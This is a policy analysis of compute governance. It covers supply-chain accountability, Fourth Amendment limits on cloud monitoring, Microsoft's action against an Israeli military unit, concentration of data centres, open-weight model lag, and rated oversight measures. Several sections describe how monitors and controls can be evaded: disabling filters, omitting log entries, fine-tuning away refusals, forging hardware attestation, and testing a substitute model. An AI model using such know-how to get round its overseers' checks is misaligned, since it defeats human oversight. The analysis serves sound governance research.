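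Hopkins and colleagues describe an invented case of this kind. A company updates a speech-recognition model that hospitals use for dictation. The update improves the model overall but makes it worse at recognizing a few medical terms spoken by doctors with certain accents. The mistakes enter patients' records, which another company's model uses to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its estimates become less reliable, doctors respond too slowly to some high-risk patients, and several hospitals drop the sepsis model. The company that makes the sepsis model may not know that the speech-recognition company exists.

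Under CoSAI's rule, each model and each connection would have an owner, and each owner could show that its part had passed its tests. Someone would also have to be responsible for retesting the whole arrangement after every update, but CoSAI's tables leave out that task. The clinic has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a change to the model that drafts its notes could affect any program that later reads them.

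The structure of the market affects how easily the fault could be fixed. If one firm owned the records system and both models, Hopkins and colleagues expect that it could fix the fault more easily, but it could also blame how the hospital used the product, and the hospital would find it hard to change suppliers. With independent suppliers, the hospital could switch to another sepsis model, but this would not help if the new model used the same faulty records.

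Naming an owner also requires knowing who is in the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The map is incomplete, partly because public documents leave out private deals. CoSAI tells organisations to list their vendors in the first week, which is easy for direct suppliers. To learn about companies further down the chain, the clinic depends on what its service provider knows and is willing to share.

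Cobbe and colleagues also criticise the imbalance of power between companies. A customer may need a large provider for its whole business, while the provider depends very little on any one customer. Small customers generally have to accept a standard contract. Hopkins and colleagues add that model providers can insist on terms that disclaim responsibility, leaving the companies that buy from them to bear the damage.

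The single-owner rule does little about this, because CoSAI leaves the consequences of a failure to law, contracts and internal policy. It advises organisations to negotiate duties with their vendors and write them into contracts within about two months. A large hospital group might manage that, but a clinic is unlikely to get a big cloud company to change its terms. A supplier could also accept that it is "accountable" for its model and still refuse in the contract to pay for any harm it causes.

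Courts and regulators can divide responsibility without the supplier's consent. Cobbe and colleagues note that in data-protection cases the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that several companies can be in charge of the same chain of processing, each generally answering for the parts it influences. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* similarly proposes allocating responsibility by what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This would deal better with the sepsis case, but the parties might not learn who was responsible until long after the harm. The clinic can at least use CoSAI's tables beforehand as a list of questions for the service provider, the only supplier it has a contract with.

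## Does monitoring cloud customers threaten privacy or concentrate power?

Monitoring threatens privacy much less if infrastructure providers use only the identity and billing records they already hold than if they have to look at customers' code, data or prompts. A US law that made providers break their customers' encryption might well be unconstitutional. But using only identity and billing records does little to reduce the concentration of power, because a few companies, most of them American, would still decide who can rent much of the world's computing power.

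### When a cloud company searches for the government

In *Compute Monitoring* (2025), Lisa Lu applies the First and Fourth Amendments of the US Constitution to laws that would make infrastructure providers report on their customers. The First protects free speech, including the freedom not to speak, and the Fourth prohibits unreasonable government searches. Courts have not settled how either applies to encrypted data in the cloud, so Lu reasons from cases about phones, e-mail and images of child sexual abuse.

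A private company can normally search its own systems and tell the police what it finds. It becomes an agent of the government, bound by the Fourth Amendment, if it searches mainly to help the government. Courts have accepted that Facebook and Microsoft had their own business reasons to look for abuse images. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent, because the law required it to report images it knew about but not to look for them. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have passed the same test, since it covered only training runs that a provider knew about. A law that required providers to examine training data would be harder to defend. No provider is publicly known to do this now, so providers could hardly claim an independent business reason for starting.

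The customer would also need a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the "third-party doctrine", people generally lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to dialled phone numbers in 1979, and several appeals courts have since applied it to internet addresses. Lu expects the doctrine to cover records of the computing that customers buy and use, too.

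Lu considers encrypted files different because the customer has deliberately hidden them, like locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected. Lu's position has since grown stronger, because in 2014 the Supreme Court required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, partly because phones hold so much private data.

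Terms of service could weaken a customer's claim to privacy. One court found that a man had consented to a search of his OneDrive files by accepting Microsoft's terms, while another found that users kept their privacy rights in e-mails even though their provider was allowed to open them. The terms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft leave customers in control of their data and contain no notice of monitoring for the police. This favours the customers, but the companies can change their terms.

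The Fourth Amendment may also give little protection to the customers the US government most wants to monitor. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not cover a search of a foreigner's property abroad, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 concerns foreign data centres.

### The parallel with encryption backdoors

The government can make companies disclose commercial information that is purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. Lu expects names, payment details and the total amount of computation used to qualify. The 2024 proposal also required providers to report models that could help in cyberattacks. Deciding which models could do so is partly a matter of judgement, so courts might treat this duty as compelled speech and examine it more strictly.

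A duty to decrypt customers' data would revive the dispute over backdoors, which are deliberate ways around encryption. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple write software to bypass the security of an iPhone used by a shooter. A judge ordered Apple to help, and Apple challenged the order, partly on free-speech grounds. The FBI then got into the phone by other means, so the court never decided whether Apple had to comply.

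Cloud companies could face a similar demand. Many let customers keep their own encryption keys, so a company could read the data only by writing software to defeat its own protection. Lu argues that having to write such software would force the company to contradict its public promises about privacy. A backdoor for all customers would affect far more people than an order about one phone. People with something to hide could also add their own encryption.

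This free-speech argument is weaker than the one about searches. Two appeals courts treated encryption code as speech in cases about academics who wanted to publish it, but one later withdrew its decision. Several commentators argue that code that only performs a function is not speech. Even if the constitutional objection fails, backdoors would still weaken the protection of model weights, which governments also want infrastructure providers to keep safe.

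### What identity and billing records can do

Lu recommends limiting reports to usage and billing data, and Heim and colleagues base most of their scheme on the same data. This data is much more useful for some governance aims than for others.

| Aim | Are identity and usage records enough? |
|---|---|
| Find customers with owners in restricted countries | Usually, unless a shell company hides the owner |
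| Apply a limit on computing capacity or total FLOP | Yes, though the total is only an upper limit for any one training run |
| Trace who was behind a harmful system | Partly: they show who rented the machines, not what ran on them |
| Check whether a developer trained on biological sequences | No, this needs the data |
| Confirm that a developer ran a safety test | No, this needs the code or a proof about it |
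| Tell whether a model is meant for cyberattacks | No, and even the code and data might not settle it |

The records are therefore adequate for most export controls but not for most safety rules. Lu acknowledges that oversight becomes less useful as regulators receive less information.

Identity checks also reduce customers' privacy. Heim and colleagues consider this loss small for frontier developers, because data-protection law mainly protects individuals and these customers are companies. But the 2024 proposal covered every foreign customer, including individuals renting a single machine.

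### Can a provider check work it cannot read?

Some proposals ask cloud providers to find out what work their customers are doing, but confidential computing keeps providers from reading that work. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) explain that the content of that work might matter more in future because users can make an existing model more capable by giving it more computing power while it answers or by connecting it to other software. Checks on training would miss both methods. Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud services.

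Goemans and colleagues describe an automated filter for models that run on a cloud company's own platform. The filter would monitor a selected group of customers, and the company would keep and inspect particular logs only after a very precise sign of misuse, such as the development of a pathogen. They think that doing the same for customers who rent bare machines and run their own software might require advances in confidential computing. Even with those advances, they doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

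A model owner can reconcile monitoring with confidentiality by putting a filter inside the protected area, next to the model, so that only a warning comes out. OpenAI's experimental safety signal has a similar aim. The approach works only where the model owner supplies the program, because anyone running an open-weight model can leave the filter out. Publishing the filter's source code would let a clinic check it, but would also help people write requests that get past it.

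Somebody must also decide what to do about a warning. Suppose 10 requests in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches all of them but wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000. It would raise about 110 warnings, about 100 of them false. To find the 10 dangerous requests, staff would have to read the flagged text, including the requests of innocent customers. A filter designed to detect work on pathogens might be especially likely to flag a clinic's notes about infections.

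A customer could also prove a single fact about its work, such as the amount of computation, without revealing its code and data. Heim and colleagues hope confidential computing will allow this. By 2024, developers had built tools for auditing finished models this way, but had done much less to explore the same approach for training. Lu thinks such methods could avoid the constitutional problems, since no provider would have to read customers' data.

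These proofs work only for questions defined precisely in advance. A program can check whether a training run stayed below 10^25 FLOP, but not whether a model is "meant" for crime. The proofs also rely on the hardware signatures that researchers learned to forge in 2025, though a customer would probably need the provider's help to get physical access to the machine.

Goemans and colleagues suggest combining several weak signals. If a filter raised a warning just as a customer's computing use surged, the company might inspect the relevant logs, unless the activity fitted a verified customer's known business. They are unsure whether misuse would require enough computing to stand out.

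Automation also makes the results harder for the police to use. Lu reports that in cases about abuse images, two federal appeals courts held that officers went beyond the company's own search when they opened files that software had flagged but no employee had viewed, while two other courts disagreed. One of the first two courts covers California and Washington State, where Google, Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters. A check designed so that nobody at the company reads anything might therefore give the police grounds to ask for a warrant, but not allow them to open the flagged files without one.

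### Policing competitors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with some of the AI developers that rent their machines. A provider with a duty to investigate customers could use that duty to delay a rival or learn about its plans. If the provider had invested in a customer, it might instead overlook a violation.

Heim and colleagues recognise the competition problem but expect monitoring to add little to it. Their rules would cover only providers with very large data centres and customers whose projects cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. This limits the number of companies affected, but the customers still covered are the ones most likely to compete with their provider. Heim and colleagues also suggest licensing providers, using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships, and borrowing rules from industries that restrict how platform owners trade on their own platforms.

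### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Cloud companies already enforce their own rules. In 2025, Microsoft withdrew services from a unit of the Israeli military, and its public statements show how much it could learn without reading a customer's files.

After interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had used Microsoft technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken Microsoft's terms. The company said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

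On August 6, The Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit this, hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

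Microsoft reviewed its own financial statements, internal documents, e-mails and messages, and never opened the ministry's files. These records supported parts of The Guardian's report by showing that the ministry had used AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". He did not mention encryption, so the limit may have been a matter of policy rather than technology.

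Davies and Abraham of The Guardian reported the end of the inquiry on June 4, 2026, in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. Covington's findings had not changed since September. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* objects that nobody examined the contents of the military's data. Microsoft had promised its customers not to look at their data, so it could confirm that the unit had bought storage but not what the unit had stored.

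Microsoft was able to act on a specific accusation using only business records, but those records had not prompted it to act earlier. The May review also drew on internal documents and found nothing wrong. A provider that monitored only usage would probably have seen an ordinary government customer storing a lot of data.

The case also shows how much discretion a provider has. Microsoft wrote the terms, chose the investigators and decided on the penalty. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms, but mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company. People who welcome this decision might object if a provider used the same power against a newspaper or an opposition party.

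This power was limited because the ministry kept its other Microsoft services and could move its data elsewhere. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move to Amazon's cloud, according to an excerpt in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Microsoft has since promised to review national-security contracts more strictly before signing them and to give employees a new way to report concerns anonymously.

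### Which countries have the machines?

A government can most easily enforce its rules on data centres within its borders. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins took a census of the "cloud regions" (groups of linked data centres) that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent offered to the public in October 2023. They used the companies' websites and customer interfaces to record where each region was and which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent there. They also interviewed ten experts.

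They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent the chips in 101 of these regions, across 30 countries. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22, together almost as many as the rest of the world. Only nine regions offered the H100, then the most powerful of the five chips. Eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues call the 17 countries that had chips suited to training the "Compute North". These countries could, for example, require an audit before a developer trains a model there. The 13 countries of the "Compute South" had only older chips, better suited to running finished models, so they could control which systems run locally but have less influence over how developers build them. All other countries, including rich ones such as Norway and Spain, form a "Compute Desert", where governments cannot use local public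 clouds to govern AI.

The census counted regions, not chips, and left out private data centres and Google's own AI chips. The experts thought US regions probably had more chips than regions elsewhere, so an exact chip count might show even greater concentration. The details are now three years old.

A company must obey the laws of its home country as well as those of the country where its data centres are located. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data from US companies wherever the data are stored. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore examined who runs data centres outside the United States. They searched for projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool, then checked the sources by hand. By late 2024 they had a sample of 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They used investment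 value as a rough measure of computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country, except China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues combined these figures with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If US companies run 48 per cent of the rest, the US government could claim authority over

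0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76,

or about 76 per cent of world capacity. This is a very rough figure. China discloses little about its data centres, which probably makes the estimate too high, while some of the unidentified operators may be American, which would make it too low. A legal claim also falls short of control, since the host country may make a conflicting claim and the company may resist.

Richardson and colleagues see these operators as a way for the United States to influence AI abroad, perhaps second only to its export controls on chips. Other countries can read the same numbers as a warning that the US government may still have power over a data centre on their own soil. If customers hold their own encryption keys, a foreign government learns less by demanding their data, but it could still order the company to cut off their service.

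### Limits, appeals and thresholds

Heim and colleagues, who support monitoring, would have providers keep most records to themselves and release them only in response to a warrant or similar legal demand, or when they reasonably suspect a violation. Regulators might still require routine reports of very large training runs. These limits would prevent a constant flow of customer data to the government, but providers would need a clear definition of reasonable suspicion. Without one, a cautious company might report far too much.

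They also want formal rules on when a developer may lose access to computing power, with a process for appeal and correction. Such rules would make it harder for a provider to punish a rival. But an appeal might take months, and losing computing power for that long could ruin a start-up. The rules also would not apply to a decision like Microsoft's unless they covered a company's own terms of service.

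Government spot checks, or independent audits like those Avellar and Grunewald propose for exports, could show whether a provider treats its rivals the same way as its partners. The auditors would need to see the cases where a provider decided not to act as well as those it reported. They would also be more credible if someone other than the provider chose them, unlike Covington, which Microsoft chose.

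The last safeguard is a threshold that exempts all but the largest users of computing power. The clinic would never reach it, but its inference provider could, since it may rent machines to serve thousands of customers. If monitoring extended to content, patients' records might then be inspected because of the provider's size. Monitoring limited to usage records would avoid this, because those records contain no information about patients.

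## How much AI would escape checks on these companies?

Checks on infrastructure providers would miss anyone who runs a downloaded model on private machines, and the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about three months. The checks would cover more of the training of new frontier models, which still takes tens of thousands of chips, but only if they also applied to developers that own their data centres. Controlling a few suppliers would therefore give a government some influence over who builds the most capable models, but much less over who uses a model once its weights are public.

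### Open-weight models on private machines

The December 2026 estimate of the gap comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each leading open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of general ability. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

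How far open models lag depends on the date and the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The secret tests may be the better guide, because developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

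All of these estimates are under a year, and models some way behind the frontier can already do serious harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that one such model, GLM 5.3, could cheaply turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users received the update.

Running the best open-weight model takes several servers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At 8 bits each, they fill 3,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 38 chips, or five servers with eight chips each. Many companies and any government could afford five servers, which have only a twentieth of the capacity at which the US remote-access rule begins to apply. Smaller open-weight models need far less hardware, and many people run them for ordinary reasons.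 A clinic, for example, may want to keep its records in the building.

A developer still has to train an open-weight model on a large cluster, where a check could detect the training. But US or European rules might never apply to the machines used by Moonshot, a Chinese company. After release, nobody can recall the weights.

### Developers that own their data centres

A developer that owns its machines has no outside supplier to check it, which may be the largest gap in checks on frontier AI. A rule that covered only the sale of computing power would apply to much of Anthropic's work, because Anthropic rents its machines, but to little of Google's, because Google owns its own.

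The share of frontier computing these companies own is hard to determine. A US requirement to report large computing clusters would have helped, but it ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked.

This gap is more legal than physical. In the April 2026 study of hardware measures, Ansari rates physical inspection as ready for use. Inspections take a lot of labour and cannot run continuously, and the most demanding audits, designed to catch a company that is actively deceiving inspectors, are not yet feasible. Still, a government could close much of the gap by applying the same duties to computing that a company supplies to itself, as Heim and colleagues propose.

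### Capability gained while a model runs

Training thresholds are based on the assumption that a model's abilities are largely fixed when training ends. Goemans and colleagues list ways to increase those abilities afterwards, such as letting the model try a problem many times, building software around it that checks its work, or giving it classified data that its developer never had.

The gains can be large. A new method of combining repeated attempts let a Qwen model with 4 billion weights perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

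*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) suggests that an ability which would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model does more work on each answer. Whether a provider would notice depends on how many answers the user wants. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 10^14 FLOP and the smaller model needs 100 attempts, or 10^16 FLOP. The extra attempts would use up the roughly 10^26 FLOP saved in training only after ten billion answers. A popular chatbot would reach that number, and its provider would see a very large customer. Somebody who wanted 10,000 answers would use 10^20 FLOP, which one chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, working at 40 per cent utilisation, could supply in about three days, so that customer would not stand out in billing records.

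The underlying model still limits what extra computation can achieve. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. This gap therefore matters most when combined with the first, because a user who owns a few servers and has a good open-weight model can use extra computation to get closer to frontier performance without anyone seeing it.

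### Training spread over many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two developments that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one developer splits the work across several of its clusters, as some frontier developers already do. In decentralised training, many volunteers or small companies contribute their own machines.

Both have become easier because newer methods let each site work alone for longer before exchanging results with the others. One project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Ten billion weights at 16 bits each come to 160 billion bits, and sending them every 38 minutes takes about 70 million bits per second, which a good home connection can manage. Sending them every second would require a connection more than 2,000 times as fast.

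Decentralised training is still small in scale. In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues reported that start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, but thought it unclear whether such methods could keep up with the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 300 times as many weights as the largest of those models. If decentralised methods did keep up, a regulator would have no single company to order to stop training.

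Distributed training by one large developer already happens, but it does less damage to oversight. It defeats checks that rely on finding one enormous cluster, but the developer needs just as many chips, and somebody still has to buy or rent them. The problem is similar to a customer splitting its work among cloud companies. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends tracking chips, examining companies' accounts, protecting whistleblowers, and setting thresholds for a cluster's memory as well as its computing power. Limits on the speed of connections between chips look less promising, because Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual connection capacity.

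### Twenty ways to govern AI at the point of use

If models can gain abilities after training, governments might check how people use them as well as how developers train them. Ansari's September study rates twenty measures for doing so, based mainly on public documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026.

| Rating | Meaning | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already has the underlying technology in production | 15 | Counting tokens, tracing accounts, filtering answers, limiting a customer's rate of use, suspending a customer |
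| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of further work | 2 | Hardware attestation for AI services, classifying requests by which parts of the model they activate |
| Requires R&D | Key parts are missing, and may take five to ten years | 2 | Mathematical proof of each answer, a hardware certificate for each answer |
| Speculative | Only an academic idea | 1 | Using the energy cost of each request as a check |

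Most of the fifteen exist because companies need them for billing and preventing abuse. Ansari also found that cloud platforms and marketplaces could use ten of the twenty measures as a main instrument of control, a national regulator could use seven, and AI companies regulating themselves could use only one. This supports the idea of governing through intermediaries, but all ten become ineffective when a model runs on the user's own machine.

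The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty measures, chosen at random, agreeing on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously. Ansari summarises the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they agree completely. Kappa was 0.74 when larger disagreements counted more heavily and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven measures, changing one rating would move the 0.74 by about 0.13.

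### Why available measures can fail against cheats

"Currently deployable" means only that a regulator could require the technology and expect honest companies to have it. The measure may still fail if the company running the model wants to deceive the regulator. For example, a provider that counts its customers' tokens controls the counter, and it can switch off its own filter or leave entries out of its log.

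Ansari therefore rated every measure again against developers, organisations that run models, users, and people who modify models, each at three levels of ability. Thirteen of the twenty measures are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against the most capable. Seventeen are inadequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and the other three offer only partial protection: hardware attestation, cryptographic signatures on a model's instructions to other software, and limits on the rate of use.

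Even "partial" seems too high a rating for rate limits. Ansari argues that a state would still have to go through commercial platforms to operate on a commercial scale, but an intelligence service running a model for its own purposes doesn't need them. Attestation is also doubtful here, because a state that owns the machines has the physical access that the 2025 hardware attacks required.

People who modify a model can use further training to remove its learned tendency to refuse harmful requests. The platform can still run a separate filter and suspend accounts, unless the person who modified the model also controls the platform.

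Ansari considers reports of safety and ability tests adequate for detecting modified models, even against the most capable opponent, but this depends on the honesty of the companies that write them. Ansari acknowledges that a cheat could test a different model or publish only the good results, and marks the rating for reconsideration. The second person did not check any of the ratings of how well measures work against cheats, so the finding about states rests on Ansari's judgement alone. The finding is still persuasive, because nearly all of these measures need the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

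### Measures built into chips

Ansari's April study rated twenty measures that act on chips and data centres.

| | Hardware study (April) | Point-of-use study (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Measures ready in at least one form | 8 or 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Ready measures for verifying claims | 1 of 6 (physical inspection) | 4 of 7 |
| Whose cooperation they mostly need | Chip makers, data-centre owners and governments | The company running the model |
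| Could any work on private machines? | Yes, if makers build them into the chips | Hardly |

The first row has two possible figures because the April study's text classifies some controls on chip-making equipment as ready and its summary table does not. The totals are also not quite comparable, because the April study counted a working prototype as ready, while the September study measured whether a provider had the underlying technology in production. Ansari describes the two scales as identical.

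The hardware measures that would hold up best against a dishonest owner are the least developed. An on-chip meter that counts FLOP, proof of how a developer trained a model, and a switch that disables a chip that lacks a valid licence all need more research. Software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays is closer to use, and the study cites a cost of under $1 million to set it up and run it over several years.

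Ansari argues that such hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies, and leave evidence for inspectors if a state tampers with it. It would not have to be unbreakable. Taking apart thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive even for a state, although a state might corrupt a whole production run at the factory. These measures also depend on the few companies that make advanced chips, and production may not stay so concentrated.

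### The case against governing AI through computing

Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the premise of this question. Mueller's *It's Just Distributed Computing* argues that "artificial intelligence" is not a single technology but a set of applications that run on a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. Large-scale machine learning has been part of that system since the rise of the internet, and has raised the same policy concerns before. *Rethinking AI Governance*, a conference abstract by Mueller, concludes that nobody can draw a clear line between governing AI and governing computing in general, and that attempts to do so are either impractical or require "extraordinary centralizations of power" that could backfire on their supporters.

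The argument is strong for AI that runs on ordinary machines. To check every use of an open-weight model, a government would have to watch private computers that people also use for everything else. The argument is weaker for frontier training, which is easier to distinguish from other computing. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* notes that nobody can acquire or use tens of thousands of advanced chips inconspicuously, and that few other activities need so many.

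Ansari quotes Hooker, who calls fixed training-compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail" because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Pistillo and Villalobos object that a developer can adapt, reuse or enlarge an existing model, or spend more computation on each answer. Adapting a model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training computation, which makes adaptation impractical to track.

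Erben and colleagues defend compute thresholds but want the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. That would keep the rules aimed at the frontier but leave smaller models uncovered. Partial coverage is still useful if the most dangerous abilities appear first in models that need large clusters. Governments and companies would then have, on current estimates, three to ten months to repair software or prepare other defences before open-weight models caught up.

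### Two figures that would decide between them

The value of checks on cloud companies depends largely on how much frontier-level AI runs on rented machines. If nearly all of it does, a few infrastructure providers can see most of the relevant customers, and Mueller's objection is much weaker in practice. If most of it runs on private machines and in developers' own data centres, the checks will mainly burden those who rent.

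None of the laws or works discussed here requires companies to report, or estimates, how much AI would escape these checks. Ansari expects commercial AI platforms to handle a shrinking share of use as open-weight models approach the frontier, but gives no figures. Some of the use that leaves those platforms would still run on rented machines, where an infrastructure provider could at least see who the customer is.

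The other figure is how quickly the computation needed for a given ability falls. Ansari puts the fall at roughly a factor of three each year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take less than 10^25 after

log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1 years.

A fixed threshold of 10^25 would then no longer catch a new model with that ability.

The same rate suggests that open-weight developers still need large clusters to stay close to the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails by 93 days, and in that time a threefold yearly fall reduces the computation needed by only about a quarter. That is the saving from better methods alone, and copying from an existing model could save much more. For now, this favours checks on training at the frontier.

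The outlook is less encouraging for measures that take years to build. According to an estimate in Ansari's April study, meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If the computation needed to match today's abilities fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 400 in five and a half years, the shortest of these timelines. The meters could still measure the largest training runs of that time, but developers too small for anyone to meter could probably match today's frontier abilities.
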